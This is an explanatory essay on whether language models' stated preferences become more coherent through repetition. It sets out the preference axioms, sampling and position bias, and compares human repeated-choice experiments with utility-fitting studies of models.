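# Do AI systems' stated preferences become more coherent through repeated interaction?

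## Coherent preferences and four kinds of repetition

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they answer questions about what they prefer. Researchers have collected thousands of these answers, checked whether they are consistent with each other, and fitted utility functions (numerical scales of value) to them. People sometimes become more consistent when they face the same choices repeatedly. Whether a model's stated preferences do too is an open question, and it can be read in more than one way.

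"Coherent" might mean that the model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, that its answers to different questions fit a single ranking, or that its choices among gambles follow expected utility theory. A set of answers can meet any one of these standards and fail another. "Repeated interaction" can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ in what carries over from one round of questions to the next. In one of them, nothing carries over.

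### How a model answers a forced choice

A forced choice is a question that requires the model to name one of two options. Buchanan and Foster (2026) give a typical example in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The prompt presents two options for an annual financial portfolio and asks for a reply of A or B only. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ends with the words "I choose Option".

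The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two things fix the probability of each possible next token. One is the weights, the numbers that training has set and that ordinary use does not change. The other is the context, meaning all the text the model can read when it produces its next answer. From weights and context together the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

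P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(A) is the score of the token "A", the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model will then name A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the context, so chance can affect the answer at every step of the reasoning as well as at the final letter.

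Buchanan and Foster show that the softmax rule is mathematically the same as a random utility model, an older account of human choice. In that account, each option has a fixed utility, a random shock raises or lowers it, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. But a language model's scores apply to only one prompt at a time, so this equivalence does not mean that every language model has a utility function by construction. The scores automatically rank the options within a single prompt. Nothing in the model's design guarantees that its ranking of A and B in one prompt will be consistent with its ranking of B and C in another, so researchers have to test this by asking the model.

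A model's stated preference is the option it names when someone asks what it would choose or prefer, as opposed to what it does when the choice has effects. (Buchanan and Foster use the term "revealed preference", which economists apply to preferences inferred from choices, though their portfolio question is also hypothetical for the model.) The term "stated preference" does not assume that the model wants anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices, while revealed preference theory treats preferences as merely representing choices or dispositions to choose. The second sense is enough for a language model. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking items by forced choice, similarly treats utility as a representation of the choices, without suggesting that the chooser benefits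 from them.

### Completeness, transitivity and independence

Decision theorists state coherence as a list of axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, in which case the chooser is indifferent), where A ≽ B means that the chooser considers A at least as good as B. This requirement is debatable for people, who may not have to be able to compare, for instance, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

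A forced-choice experiment hardly tests the completeness axiom. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that if the respondent answers every pair once and cannot decline, the record is complete by construction. Buchanan and Foster therefore used completeness differently, to measure how much probability a model places on the permitted letters, A and B. Eleven of their twelve models placed at least 90% on them. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, placed about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

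Forcing an answer can also hide the lack of a preference. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, cite the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, who suspected that contradictory choices often appear when people must choose between things they cannot compare. A contradiction in forced answers may therefore come from an inability to compare the options, and we cannot tell from the answers alone.

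Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Suppose a model chooses a novel over a film, the film over a concert, and the concert over the novel. These answers form a cycle. No ranking fits them, because whichever item is ranked first lost to one of the others. No assignment of utilities fits them either, because it would require u(novel) > u(film) > u(concert) > u(novel), which is impossible.

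The usual argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump. Someone with these preferences who holds a concert ticket would pay a little to exchange it for the film, again to exchange the film for the novel, and again to exchange the novel for the concert ticket. She ends with the ticket she started with and less money. Buchanan and Foster raise the same worry about models that trade on someone's behalf, since a counterparty could exploit a cycle at that person's expense.

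Even random answers are usually transitive when there are only three options. The three pairs allow eight patterns of answers. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of individual differences in human decision making, lists the six that are transitive, and the other two are cycles. A respondent who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore look transitive on three-quarters of triples on average, so a score of 75% is no evidence of a preference. With five options, there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are rankings, so coin tosses would produce a perfect order about 12% of the time.

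When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options. Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam worst. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale.

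This method assumes that people value a lottery by averaging the values of its prizes, and two further axioms justify the assumption. Continuity says that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than the rest. Independence says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. For gambles p, q and r and any proportion α between 0 and 1:

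p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r

Demski writes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, that replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good cannot make the whole gamble worth less.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the chooser prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The axioms leave the content of the preferences open, so a cautious chooser and a reckless one can both satisfy them.

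In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test language models on these four axioms and define a coherent preference as a stable ordering that doesn't change with the framing of the question or the method of asking it. The axioms don't include stability under rewording. The theory assumes it by treating a gamble as the same object however anyone describes it, which is a large assumption to make about language models.

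### Two pairs of gambles

A standard test of independence uses two questions. The first offers 3,000 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars. The second divides both chances by four, and so offers a 25% chance of 3,000 dollars or a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars. In every case the alternative to winning is nothing. Set the utility of nothing at zero, and expected utility gives:

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000) if and only if 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000)

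The right-hand side is the left-hand side divided by four, so anyone who takes the certain 3,000 dollars must also take the 25% chance of 3,000, and anyone who gambles on 4,000 in the first question must also do so in the second. Both pairs of answers are coherent. The 4,000-dollar gamble has the higher average payout in each question (3,200 dollars against 3,000, then 800 against 750), but the theory does not require people to choose the higher average payout.

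The independence axiom gives the same result without using utilities. The second question is the first question preceded by a lottery that has a three-quarters chance of leaving the chooser with nothing, whichever option they have named. People often choose the certain 3,000 in the first question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, one of many ways in which human choices violate these axioms.

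Someone who switches can still have preferences without a cycle. For example, they could rank the certain 3,000 first, the 80% chance of 4,000 second, the 20% chance of 4,000 third and the 25% chance of 3,000 last. No expected utility function can produce this ranking, so a model can get full marks for transitivity and still fail as an expected utility maximiser.

### When the answers vary

Because a model draws its answer at random, one asking may give A and the next B. Transitivity then needs a version for probabilities. Let P(A over B) be the proportion of askings in which the chooser names A over B. Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

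P(A over C) ≥ ½

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how a roundworm chooses between odours, also gives a moderate version, in which P(A over C) must be at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C). Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it picks A over C 60% of the time, it passes only the weak test. At 75% it also passes the moderate test, and at 80% or more it passes all three.

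The exact inequality matters more for models than for animals. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, which tested monkeys on amounts of reward, uses a strict form in which P(A over C) must exceed both P(A over B) and P(B over C). A model at a temperature near zero may choose A over B, B over C and A over C every time. Its order would be perfectly consistent, but it would fail the strict form because all three proportions would be 100%. It would pass the "at least" form, which allows the proportions to be equal.

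The strong test follows from the random utility model. If each option kept one utility across all prompts, the gap between A and C would be the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. It would therefore be at least as large as either, and softmax turns a larger gap into a higher probability. So a model that fails the strong test by more than sampling error has utilities that shift from one prompt to the next.

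A chooser who is indifferent between two options may name either, so varying answers are not always a fault. Dohmen and Gerasimou take this possibility seriously but quote a warning from Davidson and Marschak, two early researchers on random choice, that anyone who explains every reversal as indifference will probably find indifference everywhere. Cycles would then count as indifference among three options, and hardly any set of answers would be incoherent.

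### The same answer every time

Repeatability means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. It is easy to confuse with coherence, but a model can give repeatable answers without having coherent preferences. For example, a model that always names the option listed first will choose a novel over a film every time the novel is listed first, and will switch to the film whenever the order is reversed. Its answers to each version of the question are perfectly repeatable, even though it has no preference between the two.

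A careless test of transitivity could also give this model a perfect score. If the test offers novel or film, film or concert, and novel or concert, the model's answers rank the novel first, the film second and the concert third. If the last pair is listed as concert or novel instead, the model picks the concert, and its answers form a cycle.

Some real models come close to the imaginary one when the options do not differ. Buchanan and Foster built 170 menus in which A and B were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would give each label half the probability. They scored the results from 1 (an even split) to 0 (all the probability on one label). Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 and GPT-4o scored 0.009, so both put more than 99% of the probability on one label. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.836. All twelve models answered without written reasoning, so the figures may not apply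 to models that reason first. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias harmless here, since both labels lead to the same portfolio, but position can determine the choice when two options are nearly equal in value.

They correct for position bias by asking every question twice, with the options swapped the second time. Suppose being listed first adds 2 points to an option's logit score, and the portfolio initially labelled A is better by 0.5. In the original order, A leads by 2.5. After the swap, A is the worse portfolio and leads by only 1.5. Half the difference between the two leads is 0.5, which is the part due to the portfolios themselves.

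### What each kind of repetition carries forward

A session is one conversation that starts with an empty context and keeps its text until it ends. The simplest way to repeat a question is to ask it in a series of fresh sessions, with the model's weights unchanged. As long as the wording, settings and model version also stay the same, the probability of each answer is the same the thousandth time as the first. Repetition therefore helps the researcher estimate those probabilities, but the model cannot learn from it. Many experimenters want this independence between answers. Buchanan and Foster ran every query in an isolated session so that no answer could influence another.

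In one continuing session, the earlier questions and answers remain in the context, and the model computes each new answer from all of them. Its answers can therefore change, although its weights still do not. If the answers become more consistent, the accumulated text might be helping the model settle on an order of preference that it would also reach from other starting points. Or the model might only be continuing in line with what is already in the context, so that an early answer given by chance determines all the later ones. Drift is any change in a model's answers as text accumulates, whether or not it makes them more consistent.

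A memory store extends this beyond the end of a conversation. Software saves notes or records outside the model's weights and puts them into the context of later sessions. Only what someone, or the model itself, chose to write down carries forward, and a note such as "prefers the safer portfolio" may be firmer than the wavering answers behind it. If the notes are deleted, the model answers as it did before.

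Retraining changes the model's weights. A developer can train the model further on past conversations, or on people's ratings of them, and this affects every later session, even those that don't include the old conversations. Retraining can also give the model a preference it never stated. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two attitudes to risk they had chosen in advance, and its choices afterwards closely matched those targets. Coherence that appears after retraining may therefore come from the trainer's choice of targets.

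A person who answers the same questions five times in a laboratory goes through several of these processes at once. She remembers some of her earlier answers, and the experience may change how she weighs the options. With a model, researchers can study each process separately.

### Two measures of convergence

Researchers need two measurements to distinguish a settled preference from mere agreement with the context. Within-session coherence is how well the choices in one session fit a single ranking. Researchers can measure the share of triples without a cycle, or find the smallest number of answers they must discard for the rest to fit a ranking. For the novel, the film and the concert, discarding any one answer is enough. Between-session agreement is how often separate sessions produce the same ranking. A less strict measure is the share of pairs on which two sessions give the same answer.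 Random answers would agree on half the pairs on average.

Each measure can be high while the other is low. For example, three sessions might produce the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each session is perfectly coherent, but any two agree on only one of the three pairs. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two sessions out of three, so the pooled answers contain a cycle even though no single session does.

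*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to the front of the brain, tests for this possibility with what it calls a mixture model. At any moment the chooser has a strict ranking, but which ranking it is varies by chance. For up to five options, choice proportions are consistent with such a mixture exactly when every three options satisfy

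P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The three sessions pass, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but they fail even weak stochastic transitivity. A model with no lasting preference could produce the same kind of record if its first answers were random and its later answers stayed consistent with them.

Preferences can also be the same in every session but incoherent within each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. Those comparisons can form a cycle, and if the same features always come to mind, every session will contain that cycle.

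To test the effect of a continuing session, a researcher would start many separate sessions, present the same long series of choices in each, and compare the preference orders at the end with those at the beginning. To test a memory store, the researcher has to compare copies of a model that keep separate notes, because sessions that read the same notes may agree for that reason alone. Testing retraining requires separately trained copies, because all sessions with the same weights share whatever the training put there. In every case the researcher must also shuffle the order in which the options appear, because otherwise a model that always names the first option will score perfectly on both measures.

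## What repeated choice does to human preferences

Economists and psychologists disagree about why people's choices often become more consistent with practice. Only one of the three explanations relevant here implies that a person had a settled preference all along.

### Discovery, shaping and coherent arbitrariness

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. According to *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), Plott held that every person has coherent preferences, although their choices may not show them yet. He thought people make errors and show biases in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, violations of expected utility in the first round of an experiment are errors due to inexperience, and the last round gives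 the best evidence of what a person wants.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott never gave up the assumption of rationality, and that he called rationality latent whenever behaviour failed to show it. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, so studying the error also helps explain how they judge distances correctly. Anyone can blame a persistent anomaly on too little practice, so Plott's hypothesis needs a prediction that could fail however long people practise.

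The rival explanations help to supply one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a process they call shaping, which they had first proposed in 2003. People who trade repeatedly move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, even when those prices contain no relevant information. This can happen if their preferences were vague to begin with. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, writes a simple version as

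new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two people would each do an unpleasant task for 60 pence, and θ is one half. If one of them joins a market where the last price was 40 pence, she now asks for 50. If the other joins a market where it was 90 pence, he asks for 75. After enough rounds the members of each market will agree with one another, and the two markets will disagree.

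In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a third possibility, which they called coherent arbitrariness. A person's first answer is arbitrary, and an irrelevant number may have determined it, but the later answers are consistent with it. Someone who happens to ask for 50 pence to drink a small glass of something nasty will ask for more to drink a large one. If she had started at two pounds, her later answers would have been higher but just as consistent.

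The three explanations differ on how the starting point affects people's final preferences. If people discover their preferences, the starting point should stop mattering. Under shaping, final preferences depend on the prices people happened to see, and under coherent arbitrariness they depend on the first answer. Comparing results across starting points is the human counterpart of measuring between-session agreement. Experimenters cannot return a person to the beginning, so they have to compare people randomly assigned to different starting points.

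Kahneman described an informal version of such a test in a 2015 email to Sugden. He and Amos Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or the same amount of cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched from not buying to buying on the lost-cash question. People who answered in the opposite order chose to buy both times. Both orders led to the same answer, as they should if people have a preference to discover. But when the question described a policy in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, people who saw that their two answers conflicted were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. The idea that people discover their preferences may therefore describe some choices well and others poorly.

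### Seventy-five choices without feedback

*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn chose among money lotteries. The experimenters used seven lotteries, each with three possible prizes between 0 and 24 pounds or euros, to make 15 menus: nine pairs, four sets of three and two sets of four. Everyone saw each menu five times. The first 15 and last 15 choices came in the same order for all participants so that they could be compared directly, and the 45 in between came in random order.

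Participants learned nothing about the outcomes until the end, when the experimenters picked one of the 75 choices at random and paid out the lottery the person had chosen. Participants could also select "I'm not choosing now" for any menu. If that menu was later picked for payment, they had to choose from it then and pay a fee of 0.50.

For each round, Dohmen and Gerasimou checked whether a single strict ranking of the lotteries could explain all of a person's choices, which they call ordinal utility maximisation. The share of people who passed rose every round, from 34% to 42%, 46.5%, 52% and 57.5%. The share whose choices also fit expected utility theory rose from 24% to 40%.

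| Dohmen and Gerasimou: share of participants who | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| fitted one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| fitted expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| let the size of the menu reverse a choice | 62% | 33% |
| violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| switched between cautious and risky choices | 36% | 26% |
| chose a lottery that was worse in every respect | 7% | 3% |
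| declined to choose at least once | 16% | 15% |

At first, the most common violations were choices that depended on menu size, such as choosing A from A, B and C but B from only A and B. An experiment that offers only pairs of options cannot detect this.

Luck is unlikely to explain the results. Simulated participants who chose at random were nearly always at least two choices away from fitting any ranking. Among real participants, the share who were at most one choice away rose from 56% to 78.5%.

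A person's choices can fit a strict ranking in two successive rounds without fitting the same one. Of the 81 people whose choices fitted a strict ranking in both of the first two rounds, only 42 (52%) kept the same ranking. In the last two rounds, 99 of 141 (70%) did. Stability therefore increased along with coherence, but the remaining 42 of those 141 people changed their ranking even though their choices were perfectly coherent in both rounds.

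At the end, Dohmen and Gerasimou took the pairs from which people had chosen one lottery in the first round and the other in the last, and asked them which they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen first. People named the later choice in 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%, and in the rest they did not know. This counts against the simplest form of coherent arbitrariness, in which the first answer determines the others. It is weaker evidence for preference discovery, since people may have named the later choice because they remembered it better.

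The average time per choice fell from 20.7 seconds in the first round to 8.1 in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou link this to other research in which people decide faster when they find the options easier to compare. They suggest that participants were discovering or constructing their preferences as they went, but leave open which. A simple rule could also have produced both the speed and the coherence. For example, always choosing the lottery with the smallest chance of winning nothing would, apart from ties, produce one of the three most common rankings of the seven lotteries that fitted expected utility in the last round. From then on, a participant who adopted that rule in the second round would look the same as one who had found her preferences.

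### Indifference, refusal and ability

Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for indifference between lotteries by pooling each person's five choices from each menu. They treated A and B as both acceptable to someone who had chosen A in some rounds and B in others, then checked whether a single ranking with ties could explain all of that person's choices.

Eighty people (26%) passed this test across all 75 choices, 46 of them only because it allowed ties. Allowing ties therefore more than doubled the number who passed. About three-quarters of participants still contradicted themselves in ways that no pattern of ties can explain, so the old worry that indifference would excuse everything does not hold here. For expected utility, 53 people passed, 21 of them only because ties were allowed.

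Even when indifference could explain a changed choice, it is not always the right explanation. In one pair, both lotteries gave a 30% chance of 20 pounds, but the better one added a 60% chance of 10 pounds and the worse one only a 50% chance. Fifteen people changed their choice between the first and last rounds, and 13 of them said afterwards that they preferred their later choice. Most of them had probably made a mistake and corrected it.

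A random utility model could also explain changing answers, and it is hard to distinguish from indifference in these data. Of the 68 people whose choices met the two conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou checked for random utility, 65 were also among the 80 whose choices fitted a ranking with ties. Across the whole sample, 90% satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 74% the moderate version and 50% the strong one. Each person saw each pair only five times, so a single stray choice could determine whether they passed the stricter tests.

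Repetition did not make people more willing to choose. In every round, about 15% of participants declined to choose at least once, although declining could cost them money. They declined most often with the pair that had the most awkward probabilities and no clearly better option, and 20 people refused to choose from that pair all five times. Dohmen and Gerasimou relate this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between comparisons a person has not yet made and comparisons the person believes cannot be made. A forced-choice version of the experiment would have recorded answers from these people too, and might have shown them becoming more consistent.

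The participants also took a 16-question test of cognitive ability. The 78 people whose choices did not fit a ranking at first but did by the end answered 63% correctly on average, compared with 58% for the 117 whose choices never fitted one. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant for expected utility. Dohmen and Gerasimou call this part of their analysis exploratory. Better reasoners might be quicker to work out what they want, but they might also be quicker to find a rule or remember their earlier answers.

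### Feedback and memory

Plott expected feedback to help people learn, and *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) tested this. The Allais paradox is the family of independence violations that includes the earlier example of the certain 3,000 dollars. Each of the 52 students answered 15 rounds of such paired questions. Half saw their chosen lottery played out after every decision, and the other half could learn only by thinking. Choices moved towards expected utility with feedback and "less so" without it, according to the abstract. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe the group without feedback as not converging at all.

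A later experiment with 62 participants found a similar contrast. It measured how strongly people react to differences in probability. Expected utility theory requires a linear response, so that a change from 10% to 20% counts for as much as a change from 50% to 60%. People's responses became significantly more linear when they saw the result of each choice immediately, but not when they had to wait for it.

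These results conflict less than they seem to with the improvement that Dohmen and Gerasimou found without feedback. Van de Kuilen and Wakker tested only independence, and independence violations also fell little in Dohmen and Gerasimou's larger experiment, from 32% to 25%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The large gains in that experiment came from transitivity and from choices that no longer depended on the size of the menu. Van de Kuilen and Wakker also had only 26 people in the group without feedback, so a modest improvement would have been easy to miss.

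The experiments also differed in whether participants faced the same choices again. Van de Kuilen and Wakker changed the lotteries in every round, so their students could not repeat an earlier answer from memory. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants saw the same 15 menus each time. Going by the average response times, they made all 75 choices in about a quarter of an hour, and many could have remembered their earlier choices.

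Dohmen and Gerasimou summarise two other experiments that repeated identical questions without feedback. Birnbaum and Schmidt showed 54 students the same 20 pairs of lotteries four times, and violations fell, including those of independence. Hey showed 53 people the same 100 pairs five times, with at least two days between sessions, and reported no evidence that they became more rational. Memory could explain why improvement is harder to find when the lotteries change or when days pass between rounds, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

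### Moral choices over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated choices with longer gaps and less help from memory. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as long as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

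The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so least often when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and more often when different features favoured different patients. People whose choices depended on many features also gave less stable answers than people who relied on a few.

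Keswani and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, so something in the way these people decided was changing. Random error at a constant rate would have made sessions two weeks apart agree about as well as sessions two days apart.

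Some participants simplified their decisions, taking fewer features into account in later sessions. They may have concluded on reflection that, for example, only the expected years of life should matter, or they may equally have wanted to finish the task sooner. In either case, a person who decides by a single feature can easily give transitive answers, so simplification can make choices more coherent while moving them away from what the person cared about at first. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later preferences when people's answers change like this, and point out that choices alone do not reveal the reason for the change.

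### Anomalies in repeated markets

Plott had markets in mind, where people trade repeatedly and mistakes cost money. The best-studied anomaly there is that people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and the gap is larger than standard theory can explain. Loomes and colleagues review experiments in which this gap shrank as people gained experience of an auction. A study of sports card trading found the smallest gap among the most experienced traders.

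Shaping could produce part of this decline. Many of the experiments used second-price auctions, where the second-highest bid sets the price when people are buying and the second-lowest offer sets it when they are selling. Most buyers therefore see a price above their bid, and most sellers see a price below their offer. If everyone moves towards the price they see, bids rise, offers fall and the gap narrows, whether or not anyone has learned what the object is worth to them.

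In 2001, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs with groups of ten. In second-price auctions, the gap between buyers' bids and sellers' offers narrowed with repetition. In ninth-price auctions, buyers saw a price below most bids and sellers saw a price above most offers. Bids then fell, offers rose and the gap widened. People were probably not discovering the value of a mug in both kinds of auction.

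Loomes and colleagues let the middle bid set the price in their experiment, which had 175 people in 33 trading groups and six rounds per auction. They also worked out which errors a market can be expected to correct. Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to someone, but she bids £4. If the price is £3.50, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2.50, she still makes a gain, and if it is £5, she buys nothing. In both of those cases her error costs her nothing, so she has no reason to correct it. Experience should therefore remove anomalies from market prices, while many individual bids remain wrong.

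The gap between buying and selling valuations was significant in the first round, both in market prices and across individuals. By the sixth round it was no longer significantly different from zero in market prices, but it remained across individuals. Shaping cannot explain the change in prices, because the person whose bid sets the price has no different price to move towards.

Preference reversal was more persistent. One bet offered a 19% chance of £18, and the other an 81% chance of £4. Many people choose the safer bet when they compare the two directly, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Based on first-round selling prices, 49 people made this reversal and 10 made the opposite one. By the sixth round the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total had risen slightly. Based on buying prices, they went from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. The same participants lost much of one anomaly over the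 auctions but kept most of the other, which counts against the idea that market experience reveals coherent preferences in general.

Stronger pressure does remove reversals. In 1990 Chu and Chu put people whose choices and prices conflicted through cycles of trades that lost them money. The participants soon stopped contradicting themselves, even on new bets. Other researchers found that the effect extended to hypothetical gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mostly because people put lower prices on the long shots. Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn this in ordinary markets, because they rarely meet such an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick. People also learn to be consistent more than they learn what they prefer, since they can stop the losses by changing either the choice or the price, regardless of which was closer to what they wanted.

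Some other anomalies persist despite experience. Loomes and colleagues cite a study in which professional card dealers still valued a larger set of cards below a smaller one, which rational choice theory rules out. They also report that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary numbers still affected people's valuations in repeated markets.

### Stable choices without discovery

Experimenters usually cannot check whether people have found their true preferences, because nobody knows them. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) avoided this problem by assigning preferences to its participants. In an online game, 646 people spent a small budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value in points, which were later converted into money. Participants started with only a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying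 it. They could also buy bread, which was always worth 65 points.

Suppose a fruit is worth 78 points but a player initially guesses 55. If she always buys what looks best, she will choose bread every time and never learn the fruit's value. If she instead guesses 78 for a fruit worth 55, she buys it once and corrects her mistake. As a result, players became too pessimistic about the fruits they had not tried. Most reversals of choice came in the early rounds. After that, players bought fewer new fruits and their choices settled down, though stable choices may only mean that a person has stopped trying things. By then players had learned most but not all of their preferences, and they continued to lose points because of what they had not learned.

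Tufano created a situation in which true preferences might not exist, unlike in the world Delaney and colleagues built. He recruited 200 students at the University of East Anglia and offered them money to drink a mixture of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Nobody knew a market price for it, and because everyone had tasted a sample first, they could learn nothing useful from one another's prices. He randomly assigned the students to 32 markets of five or seven people. In each of six periods, the middle bid set the price, and those who bid below it drank 60 millilitres and were paid that price.

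If people were discovering how much they disliked the drink, average bids should have remained similar across markets, because people were assigned to markets at random. The averages did not differ significantly in the first period, but they did by the sixth (F = 7.09, p < 0.001). Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids at the start and 57% at the end. Variation within markets fell by more than half, but total variation across all 200 people fell by only about a tenth, so people's bids had moved closer to those in their own market without moving much closer to those in other markets.

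Tufano also tried to influence the first bids by mentioning 5 pence, 25 pence or £1.25 beforehand, as in research on coherent arbitrariness. These numbers had no significant effect, although the price in the room did influence people. He suspects this was because his students answered a series of yes-or-no questions about prices, whereas Ariely and his colleagues had asked people to name a figure.

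Shaping may be strongest for goods as strange as this one. List and Shogren found only small effects in auctions for sandwiches that might contain harmful bacteria, and none when people had more information about what they were buying. People with firm preferences have less reason to rely on the price for guidance.

Repetition makes many people more consistent, especially when they face the same small money lotteries again, although the choices of six in ten of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants still did not fit expected utility in the last round. But consistency doesn't show that people have discovered a preference they already had. Tufano filled 32 markets at random from the same group of students, and bids for a drink converged within markets but on different prices, so the students in any one market could have settled just as well on another price. A researcher who had watched only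 that market could reasonably have concluded that they were discovering what the drink was worth to them.

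## Whether models' one-off choices form a transitive order

To tell whether repetition makes a model's preferences more coherent, researchers first need a baseline, which they usually get by asking every question in a fresh session. The results seem to conflict. A single utility scale can predict most of a large model's choices between unrelated outcomes, but models often contradict themselves when the outcomes differ by small steps.

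### Fitting one scale to thousands of answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected stated preferences from 23 models. They assembled about 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes and required the model to choose which it would prefer as a state of the world.

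The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used only 8,965, which required nearly 180,000 answers per model. A program picked the pairs in stages. It began with a random set in which every outcome appeared twice, and used the answers to fit a provisional scale. It then concentrated on outcomes it had seldom compared and on pairs that were close together on the scale, because more comparisons would add little where the model's preference was already clear.

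The scale is a Thurstonian model, a type of random utility model. Each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance is 1/0.71, or about 1.41, and the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A computer adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

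A scale with so many adjustable numbers might match the answers used to build it without capturing any real order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested each scale on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fit. The score is the share of those pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. GPT-4o scored 92.0%, and a simulated model that answered at random scored 50.3%.

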